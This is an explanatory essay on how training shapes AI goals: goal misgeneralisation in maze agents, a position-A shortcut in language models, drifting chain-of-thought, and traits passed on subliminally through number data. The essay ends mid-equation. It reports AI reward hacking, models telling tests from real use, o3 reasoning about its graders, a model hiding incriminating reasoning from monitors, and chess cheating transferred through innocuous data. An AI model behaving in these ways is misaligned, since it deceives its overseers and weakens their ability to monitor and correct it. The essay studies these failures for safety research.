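When two goals earn the same reward, which one an agent learns depends, according to Shah and colleagues, on chance, such as the random initial weights, and on the learner's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns more readily than others. Brown and Young (2026) studied these biases in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession, and then offered them pairs of objects they had not been trained to choose between.

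The preferences were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held out from the fitting, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than color, but in a similar maze, an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of tests. The learner's bias is therefore hard to guess in advance, even in toy environments.

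Brown and Young explain their results with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the value of the target object to a fixed level and then stops. Suppose the target is a red cross, the level is 5, and the network is twice as sensitive to shape as to color. If both features start at zero, their equations give a value of 4 for the shape and 1 for the color. The agent would then choose a cross of another color over a red object of another shape 95% of the time.

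The reward determines only that the agent's values for shape and color add up to 5. Values of 1 and 4, or 2.5 and 2.5, would earn just as much in training. In control terms, a shift of value from shape to color is a neutral mode that is both unobservable and uncontrollable in this environment. The split between 4 and 1 came from the network's sensitivities while the total was still rising. Once the total reaches 5, the updates are zero. So the agent can have the wrong goal from early in training without any drift, and more training of the same kind does not correct it.

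Training an agent on a second object changes its values only along the directions that the object excites. Brown and Young found that agents kept valuing features of the first object after training on the second, even when the two had nothing in common. When the objects shared a feature, the agents valued the second object's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. Brown and Young's model fits these experiments well, but they used one kind of network and one random seed per agent.

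An initial bias can also widen during training. In the mixture model of Barzdukas and colleagues, if two policies tie for the best reward and one starts out more probable, its lead grows as training suppresses worse policies. The growth slows as those policies disappear. This differs from the parameter drift in adaptive controllers, where a disturbance kept changing the parameters after the measured error had become small.

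### Searching for levels that separate the goals

An engineer who suspects an unexcited direction in an adaptive controller can vary the controller's inputs. The counterpart for game-playing agents is to train on more of the distinguishing levels, and the table suggests how much this could help if those levels can be found. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used an algorithm to search for them without specifying what the wrong goal might be.

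Their method relies on regret, the difference between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, the agent trains on them, and the process repeats. In the ideal version, this minimizes the agent's maximum regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of that minimum is also within ε of the best possible reward on every mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen.

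The adversary maximizes regret rather than minimizing reward. This matters because the lowest rewards come from mazes where walls block every path to the cheese, and the agent can learn nothing from those. The adversary avoids these mazes because no policy could do better in them, so their regret is zero.

The experiments compared ordinary training with two practical adversaries. One keeps a store of 4,096 levels and replays those with the highest estimated regret. The other also makes small random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the corner maze, ordinary training needed about 10% distinguishing levels, while both adversaries produced agents that went to the cheese with 1%. The stronger adversary, given the exact best reward for each level, did well in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

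In practice, nobody knows the best possible reward on a level, so the adversary has to estimate it. One estimate is the highest reward the agent has earned on that level. This estimate failed badly in a version of the keys-and-chests game, where the stronger adversary did worse than ordinary training. The distinguishing levels had few chests, and the agent rarely earned a high reward on them by chance. The estimated regret was therefore too low on the levels that would have corrected the goal.

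Even where the method worked, some agents still failed to get the cheese at certain positions in the maze. The adversaries also did worse as distinguishing levels became rarer. They could amplify such levels once they found them, but the edits in the main experiments could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. With edits that could move the cheese anywhere, the method worked even when the original training set had no distinguishing levels.

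Armstrong and colleagues, at the company Aligned AI, tried a different approach that gave the agent no rewards on the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm compared images from 50 levels with moved coins to the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the agent trained on the chosen function and collected the coin in 71.7% of levels, up from 59.1%. When it instead pursued the average of both functions, without human input, it reached 65.4%. One bit of human feedback was enough to settle the goal, but the algorithm needed images of the new levels to produce the two candidates.

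### Language models that learned to answer A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar adapted the CoinRun experiment for language models in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned school mathematics problems into 1,266 four-option questions and trained models by reinforcement learning with the correct answer always in position A. Every reward was correct, but solving the problem and simply choosing A earned the same reward. They then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions, and compared them with models trained on shuffled options.

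| Model | Accuracy, shuffled training | Accuracy, always-A training | Chose A, shuffled training | Chose A, always-A training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 67% | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 82% | 31% | 26% | 94% |

With four options, guessing would score 25%. Some models still had the skill they seemed to have lost. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model worked out the correct number but then chose the wrong option in 19% of its test answers. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems instead of using the shortcut. Size alone did not determine which models learned the shortcut, since the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy collapsed.

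The model also showed this habit on questions unlike those in training. On a small set of 50 questions about subjects such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 72–80% of the time, compared with 24–32% after shuffled training. In one prompt, it had to choose between earning money by killing people and by honest work. It chose killing in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it had learned to prefer a position regardless of the content.

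Mishra and colleagues then trained the affected models for 200 more steps on shuffled options, which raises p from zero to about three quarters. Some models recovered almost completely on mathematics. But two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on the other subjects, and on the career prompt the model still chose killing in 70% of samples. Distinguishing examples in one subject may leave the error uncorrected in another, and a developer who tested only mathematics could miss it.

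### Situations that designers cannot generate

Moving a coin or shuffling four options is easy. The regret method doesn't require designers to know the wrong goal. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that it does assume the agent can train in situations that distinguish that goal from the intended one, once someone has found them, and that the reward there is correct.

Future situations violate the first assumption. Barzdukas and colleagues gave a language model questions labeled with a year from 2024 to 2027. They first trained it to imitate three policies that each answered questions up to a cutoff year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refused later ones. Reinforcement learning on 2025 questions made the policy with the 2025 cutoff dominant, and further training on 2026 questions did the same for the policy with the 2026 cutoff. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at 0%. The experiment shows that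 regular retraining on recent tasks can correct each error after it appears without ever preventing the next one. It doesn't show that ordinary models behave this way, because the researchers built the failure in by using three policies that all refused 2027 questions.

A simulated situation may not help either if the model can recognize it as simulated. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that the most advanced models can distinguish artificial tests from real use. A model could pursue the intended goal in every simulation and another goal elsewhere, in which case the simulations would not be distinguishing levels.

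The second assumption fails when the reward comes from a fallible evaluator. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a model rewarded for its answers may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. The two goals lead to different answers only when the evaluator is wrong, and in those situations the reward favors simulating the evaluator. Generating more of them would make the problem worse unless someone else knew the right answers.

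If designers can't create situations that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one, deployment may do so. Shah and colleagues studied an agent that earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. The agent kept learning as it acted. While it was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly every tree, and it learned to leave some standing only after a long period of almost no reward. In other runs, where the trees could not grow back once they were all gone, the agent still cut down the last one, and no later learning could bring them back.

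## Reasoning text that drifts when only the final answer is rewarded

Most leading language models now write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, for signs that a model is pursuing something they did not intend. This makes it an extra sensor for value errors that the answers don't reveal. But much of the training that makes these models good at reasoning rewards only the final answer. The reasoning text can then change without affecting the reward, and if it changes enough, people can no longer follow it.

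### Training on answers and training on worked solutions

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Given a prompt x, the model writes some reasoning z and then an answer y. If y is the right answer, the expected reward is

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) π(y | x, z)

where π stands for the model's probabilities and the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts z. Nothing in this formula depends on whether z is readable.

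The updates still change the reasoning. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this training, the model attempts each question several times. The update makes every word of the better attempts more likely and every word of the worse ones less likely. If two wordings of a step are equally useful, chance will put one of them in more of the successful attempts in any one batch, and the update will make that wording more likely. These changes cancel on average, but they can add up to a large change over many updates, as noise does in a neutral mode.

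Rewarding the final answer still partly constrains the reasoning text, because the model uses the text to work out the answer. If a change in the text spoils the calculation, the reward falls and training corrects the change. But the reward stays the same if the model can still follow the changed text, for example when it uses an old word in a new sense.

The main alternative is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions. Its loss depends on the probability it gives to every word of the reasoning as well as to the answer.

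### Three theorems on departure from human language

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compare how far the two methods let a model depart from human language. They measure the departure by KL divergence, the quantity in the reference-model penalty described earlier. For two distributions P and Q over texts s, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(s) ln(P(s)/Q(s))

The divergence is zero if P and Q are identical, and positive otherwise. If people use two wordings equally often and a model uses them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.51. At 99.9% and 0.1% it is 2.8, and if the model never uses the second wording, it is infinite.

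A model's language drift is D(P‖π) averaged over prompts, where P gives the probability that people would write a given reasoning text and answer. Nobody can calculate P, but the theorems require only that it is fixed, that texts have a maximum length, and that people, datasets and models give every text at least some tiny probability.

Sullivan and Koller first prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. They consider a model that always writes the text people are least likely to write and then gives the right answer, and they mix it with the starting model in proportions of n to 1. The mixture's expected reward is the weighted average of the two models' rewards, so it scores at least as well as the starting model. But every ordinary solution becomes n + 1 times less likely, which adds about ln(n + 1) to the drift, and this grows without limit as n increases. If the starting model is right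 20% of the time and n is 99, accuracy rises to 99.2% and drift rises by about 4.6.

In this proof, a training run is any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, even a single jump from the starting model to the mixture. The theorem therefore shows which changes are possible without lowering the expected reward, but it doesn't predict what a training algorithm will do.

Imitation does have an upper limit. Let S be the distribution of the worked solutions. The loss in imitation equals D(S‖π) plus a constant, so as long as the loss never rises, the model never gets further from S than it was at the start. Since S itself is a fixed divergence from human language, the model can't get arbitrarily far from human language either. KL divergences don't add up like distances on a map, so the proof needs one more step. For each prompt, Sullivan and Koller show that

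D(P‖π) ≤ D(P‖S) + r D(S‖π) + (r − r′)

where r and r′ are the largest and smallest ratios between the human probability of a text and its probability under S. Everything on the right stays bounded during training.

The limit is finite but can be very large. If people are a million times more likely to write some sentence than the dataset is to contain it, r is at least a million. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that an imitation run can drift further than an RLVR run on the same task.

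The third theorem is that any limit on drift also limits the attainable reward. The best possible model always gives the right answer. It therefore gives zero probability to wrong answers, which people sometimes write, so its drift is infinite. This means the best model with drift of at most some finite number ε is a different model, and mixing in a little of the best possible model raises its reward. The mixture's drift must be above ε, since otherwise the model we started with would not have been the best within the limit. So a higher limit always allows a higher reward.

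### Clear text can count as drift

This measure of drift is large whenever a model almost never writes something that people would write, even if everything it does write is clear. A model that always gives the same textbook solution has infinite drift, because people would sometimes word it differently. The proof of the first theorem would work just as well if the most ordinary solution replaced the least likely text. RLVR does give gibberish followed by the right answer the same reward as a clear solution, but that follows directly from rewarding only the final answer.

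The difference between drift and loss of readability matters more for the third theorem. Suppose people answer a question correctly with probability h, and a model does so with probability q. The least drift the model can have is

h ln(h/q) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − q))

| Model's accuracy | Least drift if people are right 80% of the time | Least drift if people are right 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
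| 90% | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 99% | 0.43 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 0.88 | 6.8 |
| 99.9999% | 2.3 | 13.6 |

Limiting drift to 0.43 would cap the model's accuracy on the easier question at 99%, so the theorem is correct, but the limit lowers accuracy by only one percentage point. A model reaches the minimum drift in the table when its correct answers come with exactly the reasoning people write when they are right. Its drift comes only from being right more often than people are, and its reasoning is as readable as theirs.

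Sullivan and Koller concede that the theorem can hold even if only the answers change and the reasoning text doesn't. They argue that this would still be language drift, because on a question that most people get wrong, the model would write faulty reasoning followed by right answers, and its words would no longer mean what they used to. But the model could instead learn to write the sound reasoning that a few people produce, as in the table, so the theorem doesn't show that readable reasoning must reduce accuracy. Sullivan and Koller also leave open how much drift a useful level of accuracy requires, and their experiments don't test this theorem.

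### Three small models on school mathematics

Rewarding only the final answer allows the reasoning text to drift, but something else has to cause the drift. Sullivan and Koller suggest that it is a side effect of learning something new. If a model can already solve a task, training only has to make its existing solutions more frequent, and earlier research suggests that reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting model. But if the model can't solve the task, it has to learn new behavior, and the way it writes may change as well.

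To test this, they trained versions of Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B that had not been trained to follow instructions. The training data was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They trained each model five times with RLVR and five times with imitation, using different random seeds, for 30 runs in all.

They couldn't calculate drift, so they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning, using a test based partly on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026). They cut each text off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other small models then guessed which answer the trained model had given, without seeing the question. For each training method, they plotted how successful the guesses were against the share of the text shown. The legibility columns below give the area under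 the RLVR curve minus the area under the imitation curve, so a negative number means the RLVR text was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after RLVR | Accuracy after imitation | Legibility difference, other models reading | Legibility difference, sibling runs reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
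| Qwen | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The untrained models often kept writing after they had answered, making up further questions. The accuracy before training is therefore the share of problems for which either the first or the last answer was right. The reward depended on the last answer, which Qwen initially got right only 20% of the time. About two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama and Gemma had much more to learn, and only their reasoning became harder to follow than under imitation, as the hypothesis predicts.

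Differences in accuracy don't explain the result. When Sullivan and Koller compared runs at points where the two methods had similar accuracy, the differences between the methods were −0.28, −0.18 and 0.01. They also checked that the models were using their written reasoning. Replacing it with text of similar length about another question made the original answer much less likely.

For the last column, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. The RLVR runs of Llama and Gemma understood one another's reasoning less well than the imitation runs did. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifted in its own direction, so a model trained on the same task might not be a reliable monitor. Training that randomly favors some wordings over equally useful ones would have this effect, though the experiment doesn't isolate that cause. Copying the same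 solutions would also make the imitation runs resemble one another.

The main result calls for the same caution because it compares two training methods, not a model before and after RLVR, and imitation may have made the text unusually easy to follow. GSM8K is so widely used that the reading models may have learned the style of its solutions well. The contrast between tasks that were new to a model and tasks that weren't also depends on one dataset and on Qwen alone, which differs from the other two models in more than its starting accuracy.

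The RLVR texts that Sullivan and Koller print are odd but mostly readable. In one problem, a customer pays a groomer $100, less a 30% discount, to groom a dog. Llama wrote that the dog cost $100 and still reached the right price of $70. In another, it wrote "2 - 25 = 23" for two fewer than 25. The researchers acknowledge that these texts are far easier to read than the illegible passages some larger models produce.

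### Reading what the reward leaves out

The reward in RLVR doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, so the training loop doesn't measure this drift. But the drift is observable in principle because anyone can read the text, and a developer can add the missing measurement. In a xenon oscillation, by comparison, the operator needed separate detectors for the two halves of the core.

In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind built such a measurement. They prompted a language model to score reasoning texts from 0 to 4 on legibility (whether a person could follow the text) and coverage (whether it contains all the steps needed to reach the answer). When they encoded texts or rewrote them in an invented language, the legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50% of the maximum.

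They then scored five much larger models than those in the GSM8K experiment, on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions that the models had answered correctly. Average legibility ranged from 97.3% for Qwen3 235B to 99.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and average coverage from 95.3% to 99.4%. No text scored below 50% for legibility. Extensive reinforcement learning had evidently not made these models' reasoning unreadable. But some of the models had been trained to keep their text readable, so the scores don't show what RLVR does when developers take no steps to prevent drift.

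A legible sentence can also mislead a reader if its words have changed meaning. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) of OpenAI examined the company's o3 model during reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. At first, o3 rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". As training went on, it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be judging its behavior. Because these are ordinary English words, the researchers found them only through extensive manual review. A monitor that took "scoreboard" literally would miss that the model was reasoning about how its answer would be graded.

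So the sensor needs recalibrating as training changes the model, much as the Rochester engineers recalibrated their detectors outside the core against measurements from inside it.

### What it costs to keep the text readable

Once developers can score readability, they can add it to the reward. Whether this lowers accuracy depends on why the text was changing. Suppose readable reasoning leads to the right answer with probability a and unreadable reasoning with probability b, and developers add a bonus β for readable text. The model then earns more by staying readable if β is greater than b − a. If both kinds of reasoning work equally well, any positive bonus is enough and accuracy doesn't fall. If unreadable reasoning works better, keeping the text readable lowers accuracy by b − a, however the developers do it.

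Experiments on the language in which models reason suggest that keeping the reasoning text from drifting can lower accuracy. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on GSM8K problems translated into Ukrainian. Rewarded only for accuracy, the model switched to reasoning in English within about 150 steps, and its accuracy rose sharply during those steps.

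| Training | Accuracy on Ukrainian problems | Ukrainian words in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Reward for answers only | 70.9% | 0.3% |
| The same, with less random sampling | 65.6% | 81.2% |
| The same, with problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% |

The model reasoned better in English, so the reward pushed it towards English rather than leaving the language to drift at random. The two remedies in the table kept most of the reasoning in Ukrainian but lowered accuracy by five to seven points. A direct reward for staying in Ukrainian almost completely prevented the switch but also reduced the gain in accuracy.

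The pressure to switch languages varies. The same model hardly changed language when it trained on Chinese or Japanese versions of the problems. A Qwen model trained on Korean problems kept 94% of its words in Korean, but the share fell to 14.5% when the researchers added harder problems. Adding a language reward to the training on easier problems lowered accuracy on Korean general-knowledge questions only from 31.5% to 31.0%.

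The Chinese company DeepSeek found a similarly small loss in performance. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping to one language. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. Mathematics scores were comparable, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek's result in support of their third theorem, but they also doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift, since bilingual people do it. English is also readable to many of the people who would monitor these models.

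A KL penalty towards a reference model, the rough counterpart of leakage, can also keep the text from drifting, because drifting text appears on the training prompts, unlike an off-distribution disposition. The penalty also uses the divergence in the opposite order, D(π‖π_ref), which grows when the model writes what the reference model would not, and much less when it only stops varying its wording. If the reference model writes gibberish once in a million responses, a model that does so half the time has a divergence of at least 6.2. A model that always picks one of two equally common wordings has a divergence of only 0.69.

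In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) propose an extra stage of training after the usual ones. It increases the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning they had deliberately made less useful to a monitor, and it restored most or all of the lost usefulness. Mutual information doesn't favor human language, because a consistent private code would predict the output just as well, so the method may work best on models whose reasoning is still mostly readable.

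Rewarding readability is safer than rewarding what the reasoning contains. Korbak and colleagues warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that training directly on the reasoning text could make it a less faithful record of how a model reaches its answers. If developers penalize a model for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without stating its intention. A reward for clear English gives the model less reason to leave anything out, although it could still earn the reward with clear text that plays no part in producing the answer.

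### What larger models show

OpenAI's o3 is the best-known case of strange reasoning text, with strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". In the comments on the LessWrong essay *The unintelligibility is ours*, researchers disagree about whether rewarding only the final answer normally produces such text. One participant who had studied o3 attributes the repeated words almost entirely to later safety training, which acted directly on the reasoning text, and the changes in meaning to capabilities training. Another replies that models from other companies are much easier to read, including some that are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. This participant suspects that the outcome depends mainly on how a model wrote when the training began.

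Outsiders can't determine whether answer-only reward makes reasoning text drift just by comparing finished models, because companies rarely disclose how they trained the reasoning. According to the same discussion, Anthropic rewarded its Claude models directly for their reasoning text until version 4.5, and later versions were first trained to imitate texts from earlier ones. Their readable English is therefore weak evidence about what answer-only reward does by itself. The trend within a company can also reverse. A participant quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which reports that 0.55% of the model's reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

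Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. This is a much milder change than o3's, because a reader with the right background can learn jargon.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published in September, reports that monitors can learn less from Astra's reasoning than from its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol, because Astra is less likely to write down incriminating information. The company found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. The reward may not have caused the decline. According to the news site Forkast, Astra uses recurrent depth, a design in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers repeatedly. This lets it do more of its reasoning without writing anything, and a bonus for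 readable text can't make those steps visible.

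## Traits passed on through training data that does not show them

Training data can give a model a new disposition even if every example in it looks harmless. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a language model trained on number sequences from another model can acquire that model's preferences, such as a love of owls, which they called subliminal learning. In control terms, the data is an input that changes part of the model's state, but the change is not visible in the text of the data or in the training loss.

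### Numbers from a teacher that loves owls

The experiment uses two copies of one model. A system prompt, an instruction placed before every conversation, tells the first copy (the teacher) that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. The researchers give the teacher short lists of numbers to continue and discard any reply that contains anything else. The second copy (the student) never receives the prompt. It trains on the teacher's numbers and then answers questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on numbers from a copy without the prompt.

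*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated this experiment with 10,000 replies per teacher and added new traits. When the teacher's prompt expressed a love of Donald Trump, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Qwen students whose teachers were prompted to love elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did.

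*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) found that traits more complicated than a preference can also pass to the student. The table lists three of its results, along with a simple preference from *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026).

| Teacher's trait | Student's training data | Student after training | Comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
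| Loves cats | Numbers | Names a cat as a loved animal in 42% of answers | 8% before training | Amjith and colleagues |
| Counts letters well | Answers to unrelated requests | 59.8% correct | 27.3% before training | Dubiński and colleagues |
| Answers in French if the prompt contains a female name | Numbers | French in 23.5% of such cases | 0.0% with a male name or none | Dubiński and colleagues |
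| Cheats at chess | Numbers | Tries to cheat in 58.3% of games | 10.9% before training | Dubiński and colleagues |

In the French and chess experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely next words or digits, which carry more information than the numbers it wrote. When students learned from the written numbers alone, the French habit reached 17% at best and required 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000. Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer can happen but do not estimate how often it does.

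### The role of a shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a theorem about a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. A linear version is short. Suppose the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ, and let φ be the gradient of one output with respect to the weights. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by φᵀΔ. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference, with step size η, moves the student by ηΣφφᵀΔ, where the sum runs over the training examples. Multiplying by Δᵀ gives the movement towards the teacher:

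ηΔᵀ(Σφφᵀ)Δ = ηΣ(φᵀΔ)²

This is never negative, and it is zero only if the trait has no effect on the teacher's outputs for those examples. The student therefore moves towards the teacher whatever the data is about. The sum Σφφᵀ also measures excitation in an adaptive controller.

Suppose a teacher and a student each have two weights, the second of which sets the model's fondness for owls, and they differ only in that the teacher's second weight is higher by 1. If the numbers depend on the sum of the weights, the student can match the teacher by raising both weights by ½. Its loss on the numbers is then zero, and it has acquired half of the teacher's extra fondness for owls. In a student whose numbers depend on the first weight minus the second, matching the same numbers would raise the first weight by ½ and lower the second by ½, making that student less fond of owls.

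Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models with different starting points. Dubiński and colleagues also found no transfer of letter counting from a Qwen model to Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5% against 9.3% for its control. But transfer doesn't strictly require a shared starting point. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students under many settings and counted those that named the target animal with higher probability than any control student did.

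| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training texts | 37% | 2.5 |

It would be rare for more than about 2% of the students in the third row to rank above every control by chance. Choosing a teacher from another model family therefore greatly weakens the effect, at least for number sequences, but doesn't reliably remove it.

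### Why inspecting the data fails

By the formula above, a trait can pass to the student only if it changes the teacher's outputs on the training prompts, so the data must contain a trace of the trait. But how that trace affects the student depends on φ, which belongs to the model and doesn't appear in the data. For example, the same numbers raised the fondness for owls in one two-weight model and lowered it in the other.

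The trace can also be very faint. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences written by a panda-loving teacher from those written by a control. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. If that small advantage is real, the two kinds of sequence differ by about a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to notice in a single example. Over 10,000 sequences of each kind, the difference would be about seven standard errors. Someone with both sets could then tell that they differed, but not that the difference was related to pandas.

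The form of the trace also varies between models. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the training data with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In larger models, shuffling the numbers had removed most of the effect. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, explain this sensitivity to shuffling by comparing the teacher to a random network, which turns a bias into patterns that only a nearly identical network can trace back. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that this explanation is too strict for small models.

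Testing the student instead of the data works if the tester asks about the right trait. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a related trait can pass to the student more strongly than the teacher's own trait. The student can also pick up the topic of the teacher's trait without the teacher's attitude to it. Amjith and colleagues found that students of a cat-hating teacher named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, almost as often as students of a cat-loving teacher.

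Amjith and colleagues also tried a different sensor, the change in the student's weights. They scored 12,688 English words by how strongly this change pointed towards the model's internal representation of each word. The trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. The method doesn't need the training data or any answers from the student, but it does need the original weights and a trait that a word or short phrase can name.

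### A preference that appears only with the right prompt

A tester can miss a trait even when asking about it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that told the students they were ChatGPT. The researchers then asked the students for their favorite animal under three different system prompts.

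| System prompt during the test | Answers that mention wolves |
|---|---|
| "ChatGPT" prompt, as in training | 97.9% |
| Empty | 13.0% |
| Qwen's usual prompt | 0.9% |

The untrained model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. A developer who tested the student with Qwen's usual prompt would conclude that training had reduced its preference for wolves.

These students trained with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues found that the effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and vanished when they trained all the weights, and they concluded that LoRA causes it. But Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all the weights with plain gradient descent. Transfer therefore does not require LoRA, though the strength of the effect depends heavily on such training settings.

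### Momentum as a hidden part of the state

A test can also miss a difference that isn't yet in the weights. Most optimizers don't apply each gradient g directly. They keep a running average of past gradients, called the momentum, and use it to change the weights:

m(t+1) = βm(t) + (1 − β)g(t)

w(t+1) = w(t) − ηm(t+1)

β is usually 0.9. A model's answers depend on its weights w but not on the momentum m. Suppose two training runs have the same weights but their momentum differs by 1, and they receive the same gradients from then on. Their weights differ by 0.9η after one update and 5.1η after eight, and the difference approaches 9η. The momentum difference shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each update, but it leaves a lasting difference in the weights. In Kalman's terms, C = (1, 0) and CA = (1, −0.9η) are independent, so it takes two successive readings to determine the momentum.

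Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested whether momentum carries subliminal traits. Two training runs of a Qwen model with half a billion parameters differed only in four updates. The owl run used numbers from a teacher model with a preference for owls for those updates, and the neutral run used numbers from a neutral teacher. Xu then copied parts of the owl run's state into the neutral run and continued training without the owl numbers. The parts were the weights, the momentum and a running average of squared gradients, which the optimizer uses to scale its updates.

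Copying only the momentum did not change any weights or outputs at that moment. A difference in the weights appeared with the next update and then grew. In a repetition with Llama-3.2-1B, the difference was 0.061 after one update and 0.196 after four, a ratio of 3.2. The two equations above predict 3.4.

Copying both the weights and the momentum reproduced almost all of the later difference between the runs, but copying either alone did not. For a preference for oak trees, the full effect on the model's answers was 0.0152 on Xu's scale. Copying only the momentum gave 0.0061, and copying everything except the momentum gave 0.0092. Restarting the optimizer with empty memory would therefore remove part of the trace and leave the rest in the weights.

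### The same trace with opposite effects

In a longer experiment, Xu trained on the owl numbers for eight updates, then continued training from the resulting state in three different ways, each for eight updates without owl numbers. Xu measured the log-probability of the owl answer minus that of a reference answer. Compared with neutral runs on the same continuations, the trace left by the owl numbers changed this difference by −0.658, +0.008 and +0.658, averaged over seven repetitions. The odds of "owl" relative to the reference answer roughly halved, stayed the same or doubled.

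Xu's equations show how this can happen. Let x(t) be the difference between the owl run and the neutral run in the complete state, including momentum, and let d(t) be the difference that the owl numbers make to the gradient. For small differences,

x(t+1) = A(t)x(t) + B(t)d(t)

The matrix A(t) depends on the training data at step t. A second equation starts from the final test, at step T, and runs backwards:

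p(T) = Cᵀ

p(t) = A(t)ᵀp(t+1)

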